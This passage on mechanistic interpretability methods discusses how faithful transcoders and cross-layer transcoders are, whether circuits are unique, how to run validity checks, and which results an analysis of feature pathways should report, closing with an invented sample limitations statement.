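The completeness ratio has the best record. Arora and colleagues used it for neurons and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to SAE features on a task that tests whether sentences are grammatical. Its method can also ablate single edges, but only in a linear approximation of the model, so the result is evidence about the approximation.

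The compute JuntaLearner needs per training step does not depend on the number of candidates, which would be useful for dictionaries with thousands of features. But most features are inactive on any given prompt, so JuntaLearner, which learns from random sets, may need many more steps to find the few that matter. On MIB, it also ranked whole MLP blocks, but no experiment has tested it on features.

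SAE errors create a further difficulty that attention heads do not have. If an analyst holds the witness features at their clean values but lets the error change, the error can still carry a backup signal to the target. Holding the error as well prevents this, but then the analyst cannot tell whether the features or the error would have compensated. Marks and colleagues eliminated verb agreement in Pythia-70M by removing a few features, even with every SAE error left in place. But the experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that the errors carry more of the signal in larger models, so an analyst should run the test both with the error held and with it free to change.

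## Checking that a pathway is the one the model uses

Faithfulness and completeness scores compare outputs, so they cannot distinguish a transcoder that follows the network's steps from one that reaches the same output in another way.

### A transcoder that memorises what the network computes

Olah demonstrates the problem on a network with a known mechanism. It turns a list of numbers into their absolute values, using two neurons for each entry:

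y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so one neuron handles positive values and the other negative ones. No entry affects any other. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two features per entry.

Olah then repeated one input, p, which has 1 in the first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature:

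y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are constants. This "datapoint feature" detects p and outputs the whole answer by itself, while the ordinary features for the three entries shift so that they stay off on p. The transcoder has therefore memorised an answer that the network computes without treating p specially.

Sparsity pressure favours the datapoint feature because it can process p alone, while the true mechanism needs three active features. Memorisation requires both repetition and sparsity pressure, and Olah found that its extent depends on the product of the two. Both conditions are probably common, since ordinary text contains many repeated passages. A datapoint feature can also accurately reflect what the model does, because language models do memorise some text.

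Changing the input slightly shows the difference. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2 and only the datapoint feature is active near p. The first three entries are then:

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input. In the network, each of the three outputs depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian near p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the datapoint feature, all nine entries are 1. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference to the training objective:

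‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In this example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a language model takes a lot of compute, but comparing how the two respond to random directions gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature from the toy model, although some ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate. A transcoder can partly get around this remedy by learning features that are barely active but have very steep gradients. A perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian includes small effects from those other uses, which a clean description should leave out. Olah presents this as preliminary and tests the remedy only on toy problems.

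### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

Having to match the network's activations after every layer constrains a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) less than a per-layer one, because a CLT's features also write to later layers. A CLT can get both an intermediate result and the final result right without deriving the final result from the intermediate one.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer computes

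e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results (e, f, g and h) and the final result (i). The other four detected that one of the XORs was false. The CLT's circuit therefore goes directly from the inputs to i, omitting the step that computes i from the intermediate results. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data found that step.

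Ablating e reveals the error. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. Removing e before the second layer lowers i to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 in the network, but i stays at 1 in the CLT, which computes it directly from the inputs.

The training objective favours such shortcuts because an active feature can write to additional layers with little extra penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 therefore give a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would give 4. CLTs that only limit the number of active features do not penalise extra decoder vectors at all.

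#### Evidence from language models

The researchers found signs of the same bias in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced the most likely next token on several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions grew steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison used existing transcoders from different groups, so differences in training may also have affected the results.

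The two methods can also lead to different explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell", as in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features work together. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other recognises lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the second group and suggests that the model just recalls the licence.

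Two tests support the per-layer account. The verb-list features were active at the expected positions on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Multiplying them by −0.7 made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The features therefore affect verb forms well beyond the MIT licence. The tests do not show how much the features contribute to the memorised passage, and because the mechanism there is unknown, the CLT's account of that passage could still be correct.

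#### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs match?

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that an unfaithful mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test with values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more, because two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every product. The disagreement matters less for an analyst who wants to intervene, because ablation and steering change intermediate results, and two such programs no longer agree after that kind of change.

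Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the Boolean function and questioned whether the missing step mattered. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how this particular model solves the task, and this model uses two steps.

The most direct proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. This may not be enough, since a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

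### How well perturbations agree in a real model

Ameisen and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness by applying the same perturbation to their 18-layer model and its local replacement model. They included constant error terms in the replacement model and froze attention in both, so any difference after the perturbation comes from how the two models respond to it.

The researchers perturbed the residual stream at a single token by moving it along a random direction, moving it along the direction a feature reads, or changing an upstream feature. They consider the last method the most realistic. Random directions may barely affect the model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the original and replacement models.

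For the CLT with 10 million features, the predicted and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 one layer after the disturbance. This is far above chance, but the error is still large. If the two changes have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the error is √(2 − 2c) times that length. That is about 63 percent of the true change at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and 89 percent at 0.6.

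Agreement fell further with each layer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the replacement model predicts effects reasonably well a few layers ahead and much worse over longer distances. Larger dictionaries did not fix this, and the largest were slightly less faithful when the researchers changed upstream features. Per-layer transcoders had cosines similar to those of CLTs. Their errors were smaller after one layer but grew somewhat faster in the largest dictionaries, perhaps because CLTs need fewer steps to cross the network. These shortcuts can make a CLT unfaithful, but they may also limit how much error builds up.

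Many interventions in the same work succeeded, such as those on the sum 36 + 59, but most of them changed a whole group of features and checked only whether the effects had the right direction, which is a much easier test. An attribution graph can therefore be right about the main steps but poorly predict the exact effect of a single feature ten layers later.

### Can one task have several circuits?

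Even a perfectly accurate description of every part would not settle which parts the model uses, because several sets of parts may be able to do the same task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) called for comparing circuits by more than their overlap. Two 2026 papers, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, investigate what it means when circuits differ and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

#### The case for many mechanisms

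In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Their method learns which connections, or edges, to keep. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. To test each circuit, they set all other edges to zero and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more likely than the other.

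This produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, which both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In eight further tests, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. A search for 20 circuits for the name task gave an average accuracy of 99.6 percent, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20.

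The circuits differed much less in their components, with an overlap of 64.2 percent for A and B. However, each included around 70 percent of all components, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 54 percent. Other search methods also produced varying circuits, and one gave different results when the researchers changed only the order in which it tested the attention heads within a layer.

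Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task. They also argue mathematically that a network has so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones must have nearly the same effect on the output. They treat the effects of edges as approximately additive, and they have to assume, rather than prove, that these subsets also match the full model. Such coincidences also become rarer with each additional test prompt.

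#### Reasons for doubt

The removal tests do not fit the idea of two independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A from the model lowered accuracy to 46 percent, about chance, even though all of B remained except the 96 shared edges. If B were an independent alternative, it should have kept the model working, as one input of an OR gate does when the other is gone. The shared edges may therefore be essential to both circuits.

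The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits achieved over 90 percent accuracy on their own, which supports the same conclusion. The researchers reduced them further to a chain of three edges, which reached 86.7 percent. Removing these three edges from the circuits already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3 percent. When the researchers excluded the edges from the search, it found no circuit above 80 percent accuracy. They did find good circuits without these edges after splitting the task by the order of the two names. But when the order is always the same, a circuit can succeed by picking the name in a fixed position, which is an easier task.

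An essential core may not be the pathway the intact model uses. The three-edge chain runs through the attention head that *Copy Suppression* studied, which lowers the logits of names already in the text. With its other inputs set to zero, this head cannot attend selectively. It probably averages over the whole sentence, and so lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once. That would give the right answer by elimination, whereas the intact model mainly copies the right name.

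A stricter test also makes circuits more alike. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for the name task was 6.4 percent when the method optimised only for the right answer, and 34 percent when it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

#### The case for one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. Five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four frequency bands, added a control condition with a natural mix, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

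Circuits from different bands shared 37 to 76 percent of their edges, depending on the model. Circuits from separate searches within the same band overlapped only slightly more, so much of the variation came from the search itself. The edges that appeared in only one condition were not specialised to it. Adding them to the edges found in all five conditions raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as in the condition where they were found. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three conditions restored at least 99 percent of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges common to all five.

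The researchers also moved internal states between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the transplanted state in at least 94 percent of cases. They chose the layer where the swaps worked best, which was the last layer in some models. The state may already contain the answer by then, so the swaps show that the prompts lead to interchangeable results but give less evidence about the earlier steps.

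The best support comes from a control experiment with two mechanisms known to differ. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21 percent of their edges, compared with 79 percent for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

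Bayat Makou and colleagues do not rule out that a model has several independent routes. They show that the search is unstable and that different sets of edges can perform the same function, but they say that only ablating several circuits together would reveal independent routes. Varying word frequency is also a weak test, since there is little reason to expect a model to copy rare words by a different method.

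#### What would decide between them

The obvious experiment is to keep the 96 edges that circuits A and B share and remove the 1,062 edges unique to A, the 1,193 unique to B, or both sets. If A and B are independent routes, the model should still work after losing either set but fail after losing both. If it still works without both, the intact model doesn't need either. If it fails after losing just one set, that circuit contains something the other cannot replace.

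One could also test intermediate results by inserting an activation from the middle layers of A into B and checking whether B continues correctly. If both circuits carry out the same steps, this should work even when the activation comes from a sentence with other names. One could also compare the circuits' mistakes on unusual sentences, such as ones with three names, since circuits that use different methods should fail on different sentences.

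Both papers study connections between whole components, so neither shows how often pathways of learned features are non-unique. Features could reduce the ambiguity by separating a component's different functions, but the choice of dictionary adds another ambiguity.

### Running the checks

#### Perturbation agreement

This check needs a replacement model that can predict the effect of a change, such as the one behind an attribution graph.

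1. Choose a traced upstream feature and a target several layers later. A direct link is nearly certain to pass.
2. Use the replacement model to predict how the target's input will change if the feature is halved, removed or increased by half.
3. Make the same changes in the original model with attention frozen, and compare both the size and the direction of the effects.
4. Repeat this for targets at increasing distances, and note where the predictions become no better than those for randomly chosen features of similar strength.
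5. Let attention respond in the original model. Any additional change comes through a route that the graph does not describe.

Small changes show whether the two models respond alike near the original prompt, which is what Jacobian matching trains for. Large changes are more likely to expose thresholds and memorised answers. An analyst with only a flow graph cannot predict the size of an effect, but can still check the order of the steps. If A acts on C only through B, holding B at its original value should stop a change in A from reaching C. In the Boolean network, the same test would show that the inputs affect i only through e, f, g and h.

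#### Inputs outside the training distribution

The most useful inputs are those for which two explanations predict different results. To test whether a model has memorised a passage, one can change a few words or write a new passage of the same kind, as the researchers did with the invented licence. If the model still relies on the traced features, simple recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

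If the analyst recalculates the local replacement model's error constants for each new input, it matches the original model by construction, and the test is uninformative. The analyst therefore has to leave the errors out or keep them at their values from the original prompt. A failed test may mean that the traced steps are wrong, or only that the dictionary lacks features for the new input. Comparing the reconstruction error on the old and new inputs helps to distinguish these explanations.

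#### Models with known ground truth

An analyst can also run the whole method on a network with a known mechanism and check whether it finds the right steps. The Boolean network tests whether a method skips a step, and the two-rule transformers test whether it can tell two mechanisms apart. This check is best run with the same kind of dictionary and the same sparsity settings as the real analysis, because the CLT's shortcut appeared only when the sparsity pressure was high enough.

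A method's failure on such a network is strong evidence against it, more than success is evidence for it. The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs unusually few entries. A language model may offer fewer shortcuts of this kind but many others. Even small networks can have several valid explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which found multiple error-free circuits and multiple valid interpretations of each.

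#### Repeating the search

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the causal effect of one part of a model is well defined for a single input, but a circuit combines these effects over many inputs. It therefore treats a circuit as an estimate and examines how it varies with resampled data, paraphrased prompts and other choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find.

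They also advise testing only the edges that the circuit names. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which adds routes that the circuit does not include. In the five Pythia models, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points. The same precaution applies to flow graphs. If the analyst restores the whole MLP output when the graph names only one of its features, the target may recover because of the rest of that output.

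## Reporting what a feature-flow analysis leaves out

Laptev and colleagues conclude that their flow graphs "can describe most of the feature dynamics". In an appendix, they write that their removal tests indicate "remaining causal dependencies that we miss". Both statements have some support, but a reader who stops at the conclusion won't learn about the missed dependencies.

### A conclusion and its appendix

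"Feature dynamics" presumably means how features persist, change and appear from layer to layer. Three results support the claim that flow graphs describe these dynamics. Similarity scores differed between features with different active predecessors, removing the closest match worked better than removing one chosen at random from the top five, and neighbouring features in the published graphs often had related descriptions. Similar directions are therefore a useful guide to which features belong together.

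These results do not support the word "most", because none of them measures a share. The closest is the size of the "From nowhere" group, the features without an active predecessor, which was the largest of the eight groups. That group could still hold well under half of the features, so most features may have had an active predecessor, but the conclusion gives no figure. Even when a feature has an active predecessor, that predecessor may not have caused it to activate.

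The appendix statement is based on the removal experiment, which tested causes directly. Features often stayed active after their active predecessors were removed. The statement is still slightly too strong. Some features may have stayed active only because the removal changed a later block's output, which would not be a cause the method had missed in the intact model.

Laptev and colleagues acknowledge in their main results that they may be missing other causal relations. They omit this caveat only from the abstract, which calls the framework "causal", and from the conclusion. They also don't name a model in the conclusion, although they built graphs and ran removal tests only for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.1 8B, they only checked which features were active together.

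A conclusion that matches the evidence might read:

In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity of two features' directions is related to whether they are active together. The most similar earlier feature is a better candidate for a feature's source than one chosen at random from the five most similar. Many active features have no active match, and in tests at three layers, removing every active match often left the target feature active. Flow graphs therefore identify some of a feature's sources, but how much of its input they account for is unknown. Weakening features from several graphs steered the model away from one theme on one prompt.

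This version gives up "most" and keeps every result that makes the method useful.

### Limits by example and limits by count

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate many of their method's limits with prompts on which it failed. They write that their graphs can be "essentially useless" when the answer depends on what the model attends to. They call their circuits "only a partial description" of the computation and their validation very coarse. Many of their diagrams contain features labeled as making the model say a particular word. To check one such label, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so each feature with that label must stand for something narrower than its label.

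These examples show what a failure looks like, but not how common failures are. Ameisen and colleagues say only that they found "many cases" in which frozen attention ruined the explanation.

Kaneko and colleagues include a short limitations section that gives no failed example but states the scope of their tests. Their steering experiments cover only sentiment and truthfulness in English. They call their ablation result an "aggregate diagnostic" and add that they have no complete causal trace of a single concept through every layer. Their conclusion gives an exact count of the combinations of model and task in which their method steered best, 15 of 16. It was clearly better than every alternative in 12.

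A good account of limits needs both a failure that the reader can inspect and a count of how often such failures occur.

### Nine things to report

The sample sentences below come from an invented analysis of 500 targets, each of which is one feature on one token.

1. The share of features without a traced source. Without this figure, readers will apply the success rate of the removal tests to all features.

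   *"Of 500 targets, 190 (38 percent) had no active traced source and did not enter the removal tests."*

2. The results of single and joint removal. Single removal can miss a source that another can replace, and joint removal doesn't show which source matters.

   *"Removing the strongest source switched off 62 of the other 310 targets (20 percent). Removing all traced sources together switched off 186 (60 percent), or 37 percent of all 500."*

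3. What remains after joint removal. A target that barely stays above its threshold and a target that loses nothing both count as failures, but only the second suggests that the traced sources were wrong.

   *"The 124 targets that stayed on kept a median of 55 percent of their input. For 30 of them, the input fell by less than a tenth."*

4. The type of ablation and what stayed fixed. Either choice can change the result.

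   *"Each removal set the source to zero on the target's token only. Reconstruction errors stayed in place, and all later blocks recomputed their outputs."*

5. The share of error nodes. Errors add up along a path, so the share of a target's direct input understates them. The figure must also come from the model under study. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for their 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

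   *"Error nodes supplied 18 percent of the average target's direct input and 35 percent of the influence over whole paths."*

6. Random controls. Any strong edit may switch a target off. Kaneko and colleagues therefore compared the removal of the most active features with the removal of other features matched in activation, and found that the first changed the output more.

   *"Removing the same number of untraced features of similar strength switched off 31 of the 310 targets (10 percent)."*

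7. The prompts and tokens covered. The model may compute the same feature differently in another kind of text.

   *"The targets come from 100 English news articles, with five tokens per article. The analysis includes no code, dialogue or other languages."*

8. How the analyst chose the examples. Readers generalise from the graphs they see, and the graphs in a main text are usually the clearest ones.

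   *"The two graphs in the main text are the most readable of 40. The appendix shows ten more, drawn at random, three of which contain no readable path."*

9. Dependence on the dictionary. The same ablation may have a different effect with a dictionary from another training run.

   *"In a second dictionary, trained from another random start, 200 of the 310 targets had a close match. Joint removal had the same outcome for 140 of these."*

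### Repeating an ablation with another dictionary

Li's November 2026 study of vision encoders shows how much the ninth item can matter. Li sampled 128 features from each of the five SAEs in a setting and matched every sampled feature with one in each of the other four. A matched pair passed if removing one feature had nearly the same effect on the encoder's output as removing the other.

| Encoder and layer | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other SAEs, out of 640 |
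|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

The values in the last column are lower in every row, so a feature that passes with one other dictionary may still fail with another. A report should therefore give the number of dictionaries along with the rate of agreement.

Pairs with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a cosine above 0.7 for both their read directions and their write directions, but 208 of them failed. None of the weaker matches passed in any of the three settings.

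Li tested whether the second dictionary had split the feature into several by replacing the single match with a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features, fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution. In the smaller dictionary, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852, so splitting explains few of the failures. Changing the pass mark made some difference, but less than changing the setting. For layer 6 of DINOv2, a much stricter pass mark lowered the pass rate from 12 to 7.5 percent, and a looser one raised it to 16 percent.

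Li recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs pass this ablation test and how many have similar directions. Li also set a good example by fixing three comparisons in advance and marking every later analysis with a dagger, so readers can distinguish the planned tests from ideas that came after the results. The first comparison succeeded in all three settings. The second succeeded in one setting, by a single pair, and failed there on new images. The third was impossible because too few features could be named.

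We don't yet know how often ablation results carry over from one dictionary to another in language models. Until someone measures this, an analyst with only one dictionary should attribute the results to that dictionary's features rather than to the model's concepts.

### Three validity checks from circuit research

Circuit researchers have proposed checks that also suit feature pathways. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a single program by trial and error to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The program starts with 3,000 candidate connections and removes connections step by step while trying to preserve the model's predictions. A program rewarded for a high faithfulness score may find circuits that score well for the wrong reasons, so Khadka tested the results in three ways on seven behaviours not used in training.

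The first check, ground-truth recovery, compares the circuit with components that researchers had identified by hand. Across the six behaviours with such a list, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components. The second check is necessity, meaning that removing the circuit from the model should destroy the behaviour. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04. The third check is specificity, meaning that a random circuit with the same number of connections should fail. The random circuits all scored 0.00.

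These checks are easier to pass than they appear from the figures. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit of that size will include many of the known components by chance, so the recovery figure should be reported alongside the result for random circuits. The necessity check removes hundreds of connections and can succeed because just one of them is a bottleneck. Random connections also rarely form a working path.

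Khadka also ran a harder control, which replaced the random connections with the same number of connections that a standard attribution method ranked highest. The program's circuits were at least as faithful as those connections in nine of ten behaviours. A feature-flow analysis can similarly compare its traced sources with those a simpler method would pick, such as the most active features. Ground truth is rarely available for individual features, so the first check usually requires a network whose mechanism the analyst already knows.

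Khadka also reports leaving out induction, one of the best-known behaviours of language models, because a faithful circuit for it required around 16,000 candidate connections, far more than the program could handle. Readers therefore know that the successes come from behaviours with fairly compact circuits.

### Calls for a common standard

Mechanistic interpretability has no widely followed reporting standard, but several recent papers call for one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, and develop guidelines from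 what proves useful. It suggests some general rules, such as checking that a method fails on a randomised model, but leaves detailed guidelines to the community.

Barez and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, go further and set out formulas and test steps for attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Their advice covers much of the list above and includes controls of matched size, repeated training runs and an analysis of the inputs the explanation fails to cover. They also ask researchers to report fragile findings along with robust ones.

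The vocabulary of Barez and colleagues can mislead a reader who knows the terms from elsewhere. Their measures of completeness include how well a reconstruction preserves the model's performance and how many prompts respond noticeably to an intervention. Neither measures what remains when the analyst removes the whole pathway. They class that test under causal validity and call it "necessity", so a study could report high completeness without having run it. "Specificity" also has two meanings. Khadka uses it to mean that random circuits fail, while Barez and colleagues use it to mean that an intervention affects the target behaviour more than others. Until usage is consistent, a report should describe the test in a sentence instead of relying on the name of the score.

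A third paper, *Position* (2026), argues that authors must disclose the assumptions that allow an experiment to establish a cause. It audits ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of name completion. One assumption of a removal test is that the edit removes all of the source's signal and nothing else. Reconstruction errors and near-duplicate features often make this false, so the assumption is worth stating in any report.

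### Is full reporting worth the cost?

One can object that all this takes time and that partial explanations are useful anyway. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes. They use their graphs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervention, and a graph can be useful for this without accounting for everything. They also point out that a mechanism may be worth knowing about even if the model could work without it.

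Lan and colleagues share part of this concern. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. One standard they take as a model is MIAME, which lists the minimum information biologists must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.

Partial explanations are useful, but only to readers who know which part they have. Most of the nine items take little effort to report. After an ordinary removal test, the analyst already knows how many targets had no source, what kind of ablation the test used, how much input remained, which texts the test covered and how the examples were obtained, and can report all of this in a paragraph.

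Joint removal, controls and a second dictionary require extra computation. In Li's timings for layer 6 of DINOv2, the full ablation test took about 1.1 seconds per pair, or roughly 46 minutes for all 2,560 pairs. Comparing only what the two features add at the edited layer took 0.01 seconds per pair. Running the full test only where this comparison disagrees with a prediction from the features' directions reduces the number of pairs to 37. However, 13 to 27 of the predictions accepted without the full test in each setting were wrong.

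Training a second dictionary is the only item that can require a lot of compute. An analyst without that compute can still avoid misleading readers by writing "these results come from a single dictionary".

The effort should also depend on the claim. An analyst who only wants to steer a model can skip most of these tests, as long as they disclose the omission in the report. A claim that a model ignores a piece of information needs all nine items, and even these may not be enough.

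### A model limitations statement

The following statement and all its numbers are invented. In the example, a housing association uses a language model to rate repair requests as urgent or routine, and analysts trace the features active just before the rating.

> **Limitations (invented example)**
>
> This analysis covers 80 repair requests in English, drawn at random from one housing association's records. The targets are five active features, also drawn at random, in layer 14 on the last token of each request. The results may not apply to other languages or to requests of more than 300 words. Of the 400 targets, 140 (35 percent) had no traced source. For the other 260, removing the strongest source switched off 39 (15 percent), and removing all traced sources together switched off 143 (55 percent). Removing the same number of untraced features of similar strength switched off 26 (10 percent).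 Each removal set the features to their average over 1,000 other requests, left reconstruction errors in place and let later blocks recompute. The 117 targets that stayed on kept a median of 48 percent of their input. Of these, 21 switched off when normalisation and later blocks were held at their original values, and another 34 switched off when the reconstruction errors were also removed. The other 62 stayed on for unknown reasons. Error nodes supplied 22 percent of the average target's direct input and 41 percent of the influence over whole paths. The graphs do not explain why the model attends to particular words. In a second dictionary, trained from another random start, 180 of the 260 targets had a close match, and joint removal had the same outcome for 135 of those 180 (75 percent). The graph in the main text is the most readable of the 80. These results show that the traced features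 contribute to many of the features active just before the rating. They do not show that nothing else contributes, and they cannot rule out that a tenant's name or address affects the rating.
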